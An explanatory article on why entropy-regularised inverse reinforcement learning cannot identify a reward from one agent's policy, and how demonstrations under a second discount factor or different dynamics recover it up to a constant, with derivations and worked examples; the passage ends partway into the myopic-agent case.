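# Why entropy-regularised inverse reinforcement learning needs demonstrations from two environments or two discount factors to identify the true reward

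## Inferring a reward from demonstrations

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a designer specifies a reward, a number that the agent receives for each action it takes, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring the reward an agent is pursuing from a record of what it does.

The problem arises wherever people record decisions. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) mentions labour economists who watch workers choose between job offers and engineers who record expert helicopter pilots. Google Maps is probably the largest published application. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) reports that Google Maps researchers estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips, and that recommendations based on those preferences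 improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the problem of inferring a reward from demonstrations to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether someone watching an optimal controller could recover the cost function behind its decisions. Economists took up similar questions in the 1970s and later built dynamic discrete choice models, which have almost the same mathematics as inverse reinforcement learning.

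### States, actions and rewards

Both fields describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state s and picks an action a. The dynamics, T(s'|s,a), are the probabilities of the next state s' given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities don't depend on anything earlier. The agent receives the reward r(s,a), and the process continues forever. The agent multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, for each step of delay, so at γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent as much as an immediate one. The agent's policy, π(a|s), is the probability that it takes action a in state s.

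A bus garage, the setting of a well-known 1987 model by the economist John Rust, is a convenient example. The state is the condition of a bus's engine. When the engine is worn, the manager can replace it, overhaul it or run it as it is. Replacement is expensive now but saves trouble later, while running the worn engine brings in fares now but risks a breakdown. The reward combines the fares and the costs, and the dynamics include the probability of a breakdown. A manager with a low discount factor puts off replacement longer than a patient one.

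Demonstrations record the states the agent visited and the actions it took in them, but not the true reward, which is the one the agent pursues. In its simplest form, the inverse problem is to find that reward from the agent's policy, the dynamics and the discount factor.

### Why a copy of the behaviour is not enough

Reproducing the demonstrator's behaviour in the same environment does not require inferring a reward. Behavioural cloning does it by learning to predict the demonstrator's action from the state. Some comparisons between policies do not require the true reward either. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that any reward consistent with the demonstrator's policy gives the correct difference in value between two other policies, if the dynamics and discount factor stay the same. The true reward is needed when the dynamics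 or the discount factor changes, or when someone wants to interpret the reward itself as an account of what the agent cares about.

Suppose the garage buys engines that are half as likely to break down. A policy copied from the manager's past decisions will replace them too early, because those decisions were a response to the old risk. An observer who knows how the manager weighs fares against repair bills can put the new risk into the model and solve for the new policy.

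Economists know this argument as the Lucas critique, and Cao and colleagues use it to motivate their work. Robert Lucas pointed out in 1976 that people's decision rules shift systematically when their circumstances change, so a statistical summary of behaviour under one government policy is a poor guide to behaviour under another. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax has varied so little that past data could hardly show what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated car owners' preferences under the high tax and used them to predict what the same people would do under other rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars together with a higher one on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. These predictions depend on having recovered the right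 preferences.

The same difficulty arises in robotics. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) observe in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a cloned policy is tied to the dynamics in which the demonstrator acted. A reward can in principle transfer to dynamics that nobody demonstrated, such as those of an object with a different mass or a road with less grip. The learner's body may also differ from the expert's. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives this as a reason for inferring the reward, since the best policy for a human arm need not be the best one for a gripper. Writing a reward by hand is also often hard. Gleave and Toyer (2022) note in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that even putting a peg into a hole, with only camera images as input, requires a non-trivial reward.

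All of this requires the true reward, or one that differs from it only in harmless ways. Rawat and Rust stress that a reward can reproduce the old behaviour perfectly and still give wrong predictions once the dynamics change.

### An agent that always takes the best action

The oldest version of the problem assumes that the agent always takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward. Suppose a manager with a worn engine expects a total discounted reward of 2 from replacing it, 1.5 from overhauling it and 0 from continuing to run it. The manager will replace every worn engine, and would do the same if replacement were worth 1.6 or 100. Changing the reward changes the behaviour only when a different action becomes the best one. An observer can therefore learn which action is best in each state, but not how much better it is than the others.

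Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which rewards remain possible. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the theorem for rewards that depend only on the state, so that r is a list with one number per state. Let T_a be the matrix of transition probabilities for action a, and T_π the matrix that results from following the observed policy. The value v of following the policy satisfies v = r + γT_π v, which rearranges to v = (I − γT_π)⁻¹r, where I is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal exactly when no switch to another action leads, on average, to better states:

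(T_π − T_a)(I − γT_π)⁻¹ r ≥ 0, for every action a.

This is a set of linear inequalities, and r = 0 always satisfies them. So does any other constant reward, because every policy is optimal when the agent earns the same amount whatever it does. More data cannot help, because the inequalities are already based on complete knowledge of the policy.

Ruling out constant rewards still leaves other spurious solutions. Cao and colleagues describe one that rewards the agent for doing whatever it was seen to do. If every observed action earns 1 and every other action earns 0, the observed policy is the unique best one, but the observer has learned nothing about why the manager replaces engines. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, had already recognised that the problem is ill-posed, meaning that the data do not determine a single answer. Ng and Russell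 called this problem degeneracy and suggested choosing the reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin, which a linear programme can compute. This selects one reward but gives no particular reason to think that it is the agent's.

Amin and Singh point out that an optimal agent behaves the same whether its reward is measured in dollars or cents, and whether or not it also receives a fixed payment at every step. They set this ambiguity aside and proposed reducing the rest by observing the agent in several environments with the same states but different dynamics. Each new environment adds inequalities that the reward must satisfy. However, a constant reward satisfies all of them, and the agent's choices still show only whether an action is optimal.

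### Adding a bonus for randomness

Real demonstrators are less tidy. The same manager, facing what looks like the same worn engine, will sometimes replace it and sometimes overhaul it. Entropy regularisation builds this variation into the agent's objective. The entropy of a policy in state s is

H(π(·|s)) = −Σ_a π(a|s) log π(a|s),

which is zero when the agent is certain to take one action and largest when it takes all of them equally often. An entropy-regularised agent maximises the expected discounted sum of r(s,a) + λH(π(·|s)). The number λ, greater than zero, is the temperature, the weight of the bonus.

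Gleave and Toyer justify the bonus as a model of human error. It lets the observer treat a poor action as a random mistake, and it gives every possible demonstration a positive probability, so one slip does not rule out the true reward. Economists derive the same equations by assuming that the agent always takes its best action, but that its payoffs include random shocks that it can see and the observer cannot. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, the choice probabilities are identical, and Kang proves that no record of states and actions could distinguish the two accounts. Rawat and Rust prefer the economists' account because they find it unclear why people should care about the entropy of their own policies. The dispute matters little for recovering a reward, as long as the equations describe the agent.

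Their derivation is short. Let V(s) be the soft value of state s, the expected discounted reward plus entropy bonus that the agent collects from s onward when it acts optimally. The worth of taking action a in state s is the immediate reward plus the discounted soft value of wherever the action leads:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s')] = r(s,a) + γ Σ_s' T(s'|s,a) V(s').

In state s the agent then has to choose a probability p_a for each action so as to maximise

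Σ_a p_a Q(s,a) − λ Σ_a p_a log p_a,

subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. Attach a multiplier μ to that constraint and set the derivative with respect to p_a to zero:

Q(s,a) − λ log p_a − λ − μ = 0.

Only Q(s,a) and log p_a vary from action to action, so p_a must be proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/λ). Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/λ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)/λ).

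This is the softmax rule. The objective is strictly concave, so the solution is a maximum and the only one. To find what the maximum is worth, take logarithms of the rule and multiply by λ. The quantity Q(s,a) − λ log π(a|s) comes out the same for every action, namely λ times the logarithm of the sum in the denominator. The objective is the average of that quantity over the actions, which gives

V(s) = λ log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a)/λ),

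and, after substituting V(s) back into the softmax rule,

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ).

The equations for Q and V are called the soft Bellman equations. Each is defined in terms of the other, and Kang shows that together they have exactly one solution. If two guesses at V differ by at most d in any state, the values of Q computed from them differ by at most γd. The log-of-a-sum formula cannot increase the largest difference, so the new values of V also differ by at most γd. Because γ is less than 1, repeating the calculation makes all guesses converge to the same solution. Every reward therefore leads to exactly one policy. The inverse problem is to recover the reward from the policy.

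### One choice in numbers

In the garage example, let γ = 0.9. Replacing the worn engine costs 2.5 and leads to a state with soft value 5, so its Q is −2.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 2. An overhaul costs 1.2 and leads to a state with soft value 3, so its Q is −1.2 + 0.9 × 3 = 1.5. Running the bus as it is earns 0.9 now, then leads with equal probability to a breakdown, with soft value −4, or to a working bus, with soft value 2. These average −1, so its Q is 0.9 + 0.9 × (−1) = 0, the lowest of the three, even though its immediate reward is the highest.

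With λ = 1, the three exponentials are 7.39, 4.48 and 1, which add up to 12.87. The manager replaces the engine with probability 7.39/12.87, or 57 per cent, and the soft value of a worn engine is log 12.87, about 2.55. The table shows the same choice at other temperatures. For simplicity, it holds the values of the later states fixed, though in a full solution they would also change with λ.

| Temperature λ | Replace (Q = 2) | Overhaul (Q = 1.5) | Run on (Q = 0) | Soft value of a worn engine |
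|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 88.1% | 11.9% | 0.03% | 2.03 |
| 1 | 57.4% | 34.8% | 7.8% | 2.55 |
| 4 | 40.2% | 35.5% | 24.4% | 5.65 |

As λ falls towards zero, the manager's behaviour approaches that of the faultless agent in the older theory, who always replaces the engine. As λ grows, the probability of each of the three actions approaches one third, because the bonus for randomness outweighs the rewards related to the engines. Every action has a nonzero probability whenever λ is above zero.

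### What the graded policy reveals

That last property makes the regularised problem easier. If every state is reachable from every other, the agent will try every action in every state many times over a long enough record. Cao and colleagues note that the observer can then estimate the policy by counting. To estimate the probability that the manager replaces a worn engine, the observer divides the number of times the manager replaced one by the number of worn engines the manager faced. The observer estimates the dynamics in the same way, by counting how often each state followed a given action in a given state. With unlimited data, the observer knows both the policy and the dynamics exactly, and only has to infer the reward from them.

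The frequencies also carry the margins that a faultless agent hides. Dividing the softmax rule for one action by the rule for another cancels V(s) and leaves

λ log(π(a|s)/π(b|s)) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,b).

An observer who knows that λ = 1 and sees replacements and overhauls at 57.4 and 34.8 per cent can compute log(57.4/34.8) = 0.5, the gap between 2 and 1.5. If replacement became slightly more expensive, the percentages would shift slightly, whereas the faultless manager would have carried on as before. The observer needs to know λ because doubling both the temperature and all the rewards leaves the policy unchanged. Cao and colleagues assume that λ is known.

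But the gaps are differences in Q, which combines immediate reward with discounted future value. Replacement has a Q of 2 because its immediate reward is -2.5 and its discounted future value is 4.5. A manager who enjoyed replacing engines, with an immediate reward of 2, and expected no future value from it would have the same Q. The percentages for worn engines cannot distinguish the two cases. Cao and colleagues regard disentangling immediate rewards from future ones as the fundamental challenge of the subject.

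One further ambiguity, a constant added to the reward, is permanent. If the reward for every action in every state rises by the same number c, the agent collects an extra c at each step for ever, worth c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ). Every V(s) therefore rises by c/(1 − γ), and so does every Q(s,a), because c + γc/(1 − γ) = c/(1 − γ). The policy depends only on the difference Q(s,a) − V(s), so it does not change. Because this holds for any dynamics and any discount factor, no further demonstrations can detect c, but a reward that is off by a constant still yields the right policy everywhere. An observer can therefore identify the reward at best up to a constant, meaning that every reward fitting the data differs from the true one only by the same number added throughout.

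A single agent's policy in one environment is not enough to identify its reward, because the policy does not determine the soft value of each state, and many different rewards fit it equally well. Cao and colleagues proved that adding demonstrations from a second agent with the same reward but a different discount factor or sufficiently different dynamics can identify the reward up to a constant.

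## Why one agent's behaviour fits many rewards

An observer who knows an entropy-regularised agent's policy, dynamics, discount factor and temperature can write down every reward that would produce that policy. Cao and colleagues proved the formula for these rewards, in which one number can be chosen freely for each state.

### The formula

According to the softmax rule, π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ). Taking logarithms, multiplying by λ and writing out Q gives

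λ log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_s' T(s'|s,a) V(s') − V(s).

The observer knows the left-hand side. On the right, both the reward and the soft values are unknown. If someone told the observer the soft values, the reward would follow by moving terms across:

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ_s' T(s'|s,a) V(s').

A policy and a set of soft values are therefore compatible with at most one reward. Cao and colleagues add that, for any policy that gives every action a positive probability, the soft values can be any function v that assigns a number to each state. If v replaces V in the formula, an agent that pursues the resulting reward will follow exactly that policy, and its soft values will be v.

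Any policy that gives every action a positive probability is therefore optimal for some reward, so observing a single such policy cannot refute the model. This is true at every discount factor, so an observer who does not know γ cannot infer it from the policy either.

The simplest choice is v = 0 everywhere, which gives r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s). Under this reward, the more likely the agent is to take an action in a given state, the higher the reward for that action. This is the regularised counterpart of the spurious reward that favours whatever the agent was seen to do.

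### The proof

The formula came from assuming that V is the agent's soft value. It remains to show that if an observer makes up a function v and builds a reward from it, an agent with that reward has soft values v. Let V be the agent's soft value under the constructed reward, and let g(s) = (V(s) − v(s))/λ. The proof must show that g is zero in every state.

The soft Bellman equation for V is

V(s) = λ log Σ_a exp((r(s,a) + γ Σ_s' T(s'|s,a) V(s'))/λ).

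Substituting the constructed reward turns the exponent into log π(a|s) + v(s)/λ + γ Σ_s' T(s'|s,a) g(s'). The term v(s)/λ is the same for every action, so it comes out of the sum and moves to the left. That leaves

exp(g(s)) = Σ_a π(a|s) exp(γ Σ_s' T(s'|s,a) g(s')).

The right-hand side is an average of exponentials, weighted by the policy's probabilities. Because the exponential curve bends upwards, Jensen's inequality implies that this average is never less than the exponential of the average exponent. For example, the average of e⁰ and e² is about 4.19, while e¹ is about 2.72.

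Start with the state where the gap is smallest, and call that smallest gap m. Jensen's inequality, applied to the average over actions, gives

exp(m) ≥ exp(γ × the average of g over the next states).

An average of gaps cannot be smaller than the smallest gap, so the right-hand side is at least exp(γm). Therefore m ≥ γm. Since γ is less than 1, m cannot be negative.

Let M be the largest gap. At the state where it occurs, we apply Jensen's inequality again, this time to the average over next states inside each exponential. Moving that average outside can only increase the right-hand side, so exp(M) is at most an average of the numbers exp(γg(s')). Each of these is at most exp(γM), so M ≤ γM. Since γ < 1, M cannot be positive.

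If the smallest gap is at least zero and the largest is at most zero, then every gap is zero, so V = v. Putting v and the constructed reward into the softmax rule gives the policy the observer started with.

A shorter proof uses Kang's result that the soft Bellman equations have only one solution. Substituting v into the equation for V above, with the constructed reward, turns the sum over actions into exp(v(s)/λ) times the sum of the policy's probabilities. Those probabilities sum to 1, so the equation gives v(s). Therefore v is a solution and, since there is only one, V = v.

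### Counting the free numbers

Cao and colleagues also explain the result by counting unknowns. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk unknown numbers. The policy gives only k − 1 independent numbers per state, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. This leaves nk − n(k − 1) = n numbers free, which are the values v(s).

One of these degrees of freedom is harmless, because raising v by c in every state only adds the constant (1 − γ)c to every reward. The other n − 1 matter because they change the differences in reward between states or actions.

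Cao and colleagues showed this effect in a numerical experiment. They generated a random reward and random dynamics for an environment with 10 states and 5 actions, set λ = 1 and γ = 0.95, and computed the optimal policy. The reward has 50 entries, while the policy has 40 independent probabilities. They then used an optimisation algorithm to search for a reward and soft values that fit the exact policy and dynamics, starting from six random guesses. The errors in the action probabilities were on the order of one in ten thousand, but the rewards it found were wrong. Sampling error cannot explain this, because the algorithm used the true policy rather than an estimate.

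*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* describes this ambiguity geometrically, as a flat likelihood along the family of rewards that fit the data. An algorithm can move along this family without changing its fit, so the reward it returns depends on where it started or on an extra rule for choosing among them.

Many rewards still fit the agent's behaviour when it acts for a fixed number of steps, T. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the formula for this case, allowing both the policy and the reward to change from step to step. The soft value must be zero at the end, but it can take any value in each of the n states at each of the T earlier steps, which leaves nT free numbers. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to very general state and action spaces, including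 continuous ones, again for a fixed number of steps.

### What the policy mixes together

The policy depends on immediate reward and discounted future value only through their sum, Q, and the formula shows how one can replace the other. If the observer raises the assumed value of a state by 1, the reward for every action taken in that state rises by 1, and the reward for any action that might lead there falls by γ times the probability of reaching it. The agent earns less for heading towards the state but more once it arrives, and these changes cancel, so its behaviour stays the same.

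### Potential shaping

Researchers had met this kind of cancellation before, when designing rewards. A designer who wants an agent to learn faster may add bonuses for apparent progress, such as getting closer to a goal. Badly chosen bonuses change which behaviour is best. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced some well-known failures of this sort to the form of the bonus and identified a form that never changes the best behaviour.

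The designer picks a potential Φ(s), which is any function of the state, and adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward whenever the agent goes from s to s'. Over a whole trajectory the additions telescope. The γΦ(s₁) from the first step cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and so on, until only the starting term is left:

Σ_t γ^t (γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)) = −Φ(s₀).

All policies that start in s₀ therefore gain or lose the same amount, so their ranking does not change. Designers usually set the potential to zero at terminal states, where the process stops, so that no leftover term depends on how the process ended.

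*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an agent going round in a circle can earn a positive shaping bonus at every step, so it is not quite right to explain the result, as people sometimes do, by saying that the agent earns nothing from shaping on such a path. With γ = 0.9 and a potential of −1 everywhere, for instance, the bonus is 0.1 per step. This doesn't change which behaviour is best, because the agent would earn the same bonus whatever it did.

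The argument also holds for entropy-regularised agents, because shaping does not affect the entropy bonus, which depends only on the policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) proves that shaping lowers the regularised agent's Q(s,a) by Φ(s) for every action in state s. The differences in Q between actions therefore stay the same, so the policy does too.

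The family of Cao and colleagues has the same structure. Take two rewards that fit one policy, built from soft values v₁ and v₂. When the first is subtracted from the second, the terms in log π cancel and the difference is

(v₂(s) − v₁(s)) − γ Σ_s' T(s'|s,a) (v₂(s') − v₁(s')).

This is a shaping term with potential Φ = v₁ − v₂, averaged over the next state. Kang states that two rewards of the form r(s,a) lead to the same regularised policy exactly when they differ by such a term. Economists had an equivalent result by 2002.

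### Two states and two rewards

A simple example has two states, A and B, and two deterministic actions. "Stay" keeps the agent where it is, and "move" takes it to the other state. Let λ = 1 and γ = 0.9.

Reward 1 is zero for every action in both states. Both states therefore have the same soft value V, which satisfies V = log(2 exp(0.9V)) = log 2 + 0.9V, so V = 10 log 2, or about 6.93. This value comes entirely from the entropy bonus. All actions have the same Q, so the agent chooses each with probability one half.

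Reward 2 is Reward 1 plus a shaping term with potential 0 at A and 1 at B. Staying at A earns 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, and moving from A to B earns 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. Staying at B earns 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1, and moving back to A earns 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1. Subtracting the potential from the old soft values gives the new values used to compute Q in the table, 6.93 at A and 5.93 at B.

| State and action | Reward 1 | Q under Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Q under Reward 2 | Probability under either |
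|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0 | 6.24 | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 6.93 = 6.24 | 50% |
| A, move | 0 | 6.24 | 0.9 | 0.9 + 0.9 × 5.93 = 6.24 | 50% |
| B, stay | 0 | 6.24 | −0.1 | −0.1 + 0.9 × 5.93 = 5.24 | 50% |
| B, move | 0 | 6.24 | −1 | −1 + 0.9 × 6.93 = 5.24 | 50% |

The soft values are consistent with these figures, since 6.24 + log 2 = 6.93 and 5.24 + log 2 = 5.93. The two actions have equal Q in each state, so the agent again chooses each with probability 1/2.

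An agent at A is indifferent between earning nothing and earning 0.9 by moving to B, because later losses cancel the 0.9. If the agent stays at B for good, it loses 0.1 at every later step, for a total discounted loss of 0.1 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.9. If it comes straight back, it loses 1 one step later, which is also a discounted loss of 0.9.

The potential can be any size. A potential of 100 at B gives rewards of 0, 90, −10 and −100, and a potential of −100 reverses the signs. The agent still chooses evenly in both cases, so an observer who watched it forever would not learn whether it finds B pleasant or unpleasant. A second source of demonstrations is useful because the two rewards lead to different behaviour when γ or the dynamics change.

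### When shaping does not cover the whole family

Cao and colleagues remark that shaping potentials do not describe all the rewards consistent with a given policy when the dynamics are fixed. This does not contradict the equivalence above, because they are comparing their theorem with that of Ng and colleagues, which concerns a different kind of agent and a stronger kind of safety.

Ng and colleagues asked which bonuses are safe in every environment for agents that always take the best action. Their theorem has a converse, which *Robusta* (2021), a paper on feature selection, restates in full. If a bonus does not come from a potential, then for some dynamics and some reward, every policy that is optimal with the bonus is suboptimal without it. Such a bonus may still be harmless in the particular environment an observer sees.

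An agent that always takes the best action can behave the same way under many different rewards. Skalse and colleagues describe all the rewards that share the same optimal actions in one environment. Each state s can have any value Ψ(s). For each optimal action, the reward plus the discounted next value must equal Ψ(s), and for every other action, this total can fall short of Ψ(s) by any positive amount. With n states, k actions and one best action per state, there are n free values and n(k − 1) free shortfalls, so all nk rewards remain adjustable within limits.

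An entropy-regularised agent's policy determines how far each action's value Q(s,a) falls short of the state's value V(s), because V(s) − Q(s,a) = −λ log π(a|s). Only the state values remain free, and changing them is the same as shaping the reward. The agent's randomness therefore reduces the ambiguity from nk numbers, one for each state-action pair, to n, one for each state.

Shaping also fails to account for all the ambiguity when the reward depends on the next state, as in r(s,a,s'). Skalse and colleagues call the remaining ambiguity S'-redistribution, which covers any change to the reward that leaves its average over next states, r(s,a), unchanged. They prove that an entropy-regularised policy determines a reward of this form only up to potential shaping and S'-redistribution. The same holds for a Boltzmann-rational agent, which applies the softmax rule to the unregularised Q, so the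 ambiguity does not depend on the entropy bonus.

Running the worn engine earns the garage manager 0.9 on average, and the bus is equally likely to break down or keep working. The manager might earn 0.9 in both cases, or lose 1.1 after a breakdown and earn 2.9 otherwise. Both rewards average 0.9, so the manager behaves the same way under either. If better engines cut the chance of a breakdown to a quarter, the average stays at 0.9 under the first reward but rises to 1.9 under the second.

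Cao and colleagues leave out S'-redistribution because, in a fixed environment, any reward that depends on the next state can be replaced by its average. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that this simplification hides part of the ambiguity. Both points are right, because the average is enough to explain behaviour already observed but, as the garage example shows, not to predict behaviour under new dynamics. S'-redistribution does not arise for rewards of the form r(s,a), but using that form assumes that the agent's reward for an action does not depend on the next state.

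The theorem of Cao and colleagues assumes that the policy is known in every state. But if the agent cannot reach some states from where it starts, its demonstrations do not show its policy there, and any rewards in those states fit the demonstrations equally well.

### The trajectory formula and the short-sighted demonstrator

Many inverse reinforcement learning algorithms, known as maximum-entropy methods, begin with a formula for the probability of a whole trajectory τ and not with a policy. In a common version,

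P(τ) = (ρ(s₀)/Z) × Π_t T(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t) × exp(Σ_t r(s_t,a_t)),

where ρ(s₀) is the probability of the starting state and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula makes trajectories with a high total reward exponentially more likely than the dynamics alone would.

According to Cao and colleagues, researchers who use this formula make "the tacit assumption that the demonstrator agent is myopic". They argue that, for an entropy-regularised agent, the formula amounts to assuming that π(a|s) is proportional to exp(r(s,a)), so that the agent weighs only the immediate reward. In terms of their theorem, this means taking λ = 1 and a soft value that is the same in every state, which gives the agent no reason to prefer one next state to another.

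Cao and colleagues qualify this remark by noting that, when the dynamics are deterministic, the formula does fit a regularised agent that plans ahead. Suppose the agent acts for a fixed number of steps without discounting, and λ = 1. The log-probability of each action is then r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t), where V depends on the time left. Summing these along the trajectory cancels the intermediate soft values and leaves the total reward minus the soft value of the starting state, as the formula requires. With random dynamics, the terms no longer cancel, because the agent chooses according to the average soft value of the states it might reach, while the trajectory passes through only one of them.

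The soft value function v can be anything, so we can assume it is constant and still reproduce the observed policy, using the reward λ log π(a|s) plus a constant. Cao and colleagues show that guided cost learning, a well-known algorithm of this type, generally finds such a reward once it allows for random dynamics and for rewards that change over time. They warn that this reward may not predict what an agent would do under other dynamics.

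The short-sighted reading can also badly misrepresent what the agent likes. An observer who assumes constant soft values would take the logarithms of the garage manager's three choice probabilities for a worn engine, 57.4, 34.8 and 7.8 per cent, and infer rewards of −0.55 for replacing, −1.05 for overhauling and −2.55 for running on, up to an additive constant. The true immediate rewards, −2.5, −1.2 and 0.9, are in the opposite order. The manager replaces engines despite the low immediate reward because of what a new engine is worth later, and the observer mistakes this for a liking for replacing engines.

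## What a second discount factor reveals

The gains and losses in a shaping term cancel only at the discount factor for which the term was built. Two rewards that fit one agent equally well may therefore imply different behaviour for a second agent that has the same reward and dynamics but a different discount factor.

### The leftover incentive

Let the first agent have discount factor γ₁ and the second γ₂. Take a reward that fits the first agent and add a shaping term built for γ₁ from some potential Φ. Splitting γ₁ into γ₂ and the remainder gives

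γ₁E[Φ(s')] − Φ(s) = (γ₂E[Φ(s')] − Φ(s)) + (γ₁ − γ₂)E[Φ(s')].

The first bracket on the right is a proper shaping term for γ₂, so it leaves the second agent's policy unchanged. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues, 2022) also proves this. Only the remaining term, (γ₁ − γ₂)E[Φ(s')], can therefore change the second agent's policy. If the second agent is less patient than the first (γ₂ < γ₁), this term is a bonus for reaching high-potential states, and it draws the agent towards them because no later loss cancels it. If the second agent is more patient (γ₂ > γ₁), the sign flips and the term pushes the agent away from those states.

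The remaining ambiguity in the reward can be large enough to reverse a decision. Skalse and Abate describe an agent in state s₀ that can go to s₁ or s₂, and give s₁ a potential of X and the other states a potential of zero. Under γ₁, the agent behaves the same way whatever the value of X. Under a smaller γ₂, a large positive X makes s₁ the better destination, and a large negative X makes s₂ better. Demonstrations under γ₁ therefore can't determine which of the two states an agent with γ₂ should choose.

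This effect extends beyond one small environment. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, rely on the fact that any reward has a shaped counterpart that looks the same under one discount factor and very different under another. This makes it hard to predict the second agent from the first agent's demonstrations alone, but an observer who can watch both agents can learn about Φ from the second agent's behaviour.

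### The two-state example at a second discount factor

In the earlier example with states A and B, Reward 1 was zero everywhere, while Reward 2 gave 0 for staying at A, 0.9 for moving to B, −0.1 for staying at B and −1 for moving back to A. Under both rewards, an agent with γ = 0.9 was equally likely to stay or move.

A second agent with γ = 0.5 still has no reason to prefer either action under Reward 1. Under Reward 2, the leftover is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 for every step that ends in B and zero for every step that ends in A. On a round trip from A, the agent still receives 0.9 on the way out, but the loss of 1 on the way back is now discounted to 0.5, leaving a net gain of 0.4.

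To find the new probabilities, drop the part of the reward that is harmless at γ = 0.5 and keep the payment of 0.4. From either state, one action then leads to A for nothing and the other leads to B for 0.4. Because A and B offer the same two options, they have the same soft value, so the discounted future is worth the same whichever action the agent takes. The options differ by exactly 0.4, and the softmax rule gives

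probability of going to B = e^0.4/(1 + e^0.4) = 1.492/2.492 ≈ 0.599,

from A and from B alike. The same calculation works for any other discount factor.

| Second agent's γ | Leftover payment for landing in B | Probability of B under Reward 1 | Probability of B under Reward 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 50% | 71.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 50% | 59.9% |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 50% | 52.5% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
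| 0.99 | −0.09 | 50% | 47.8% |

The two rewards give the same behaviour only at γ = 0.9, the discount factor the shaping term was built for. At discount factors near 0.9, the behaviour differs only slightly, so an observer would need many demonstrations to notice the difference.

### Working backwards from the two policies

An observer does not know the reward and has to run this calculation in reverse. Suppose the first agent, with γ = 0.9, goes to B half the time, and the second, with γ = 0.5, goes there with probability 0.599. Let v₁ and v₂ be their unknown soft values. The formula for the reward, r = log π + v − γE[v(s')], must give the same answer for both agents because they share one reward. For staying at A, this requires

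log 0.5 + v₁(A) − 0.9v₁(A) = log 0.401 + v₂(A) − 0.5v₂(A),

and for moving from A to B,

log 0.5 + v₁(A) − 0.9v₁(B) = log 0.599 + v₂(A) − 0.5v₂(B).

Let d₁ = v₁(A) − v₁(B) and d₂ = v₂(A) − v₂(B) be the gaps in value between the two states. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves 0.9d₁ = log(0.599/0.401) + 0.5d₂. The logarithm is 0.4, so

0.9d₁ − 0.5d₂ = 0.4.

Another equation comes from comparing staying at A with moving from B to A. Both actions end in A, and each agent takes them equally often, so subtracting one from the other removes the policies and the future values. What remains is

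d₁ − d₂ = 0.

The only solution is d₁ = d₂ = 1. The observer can set v₁(B) to 0 and v₁(A) to 1, and the formula then gives rewards of −0.593 for staying at A, 0.307 for moving to B, −0.693 for staying at B and −1.593 for moving back to A. Each is 0.593 below the corresponding entry of Reward 2, so the observer has recovered Reward 2 up to a constant.

If the second agent had also chosen evenly, the 0.4 and both gaps would have been zero, and the answer would have been Reward 1. If the second agent had shared the first's discount factor, both equations would have reduced to d₁ = d₂, leaving the size of the gap unknown.

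The two policies can also rule out a shared reward, whereas some reward can always explain a single policy. Suppose the second agent went to B with probability 0.599 from A but 0.7 from B, while the first still chose evenly. Then 0.9d₁ − 0.5d₂ would have to be 0.4 to match the actions at A and log(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, to match those at B, so no reward could explain both agents.

### An agent that ignores the future

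The calculation is simplest when the second agent is myopic, with γ₂ = 0. Its choices compare immediate rewards directly, so

r(s,a) − r(s,b) = λ log(π₂(a|s)/π₂(b|s)).

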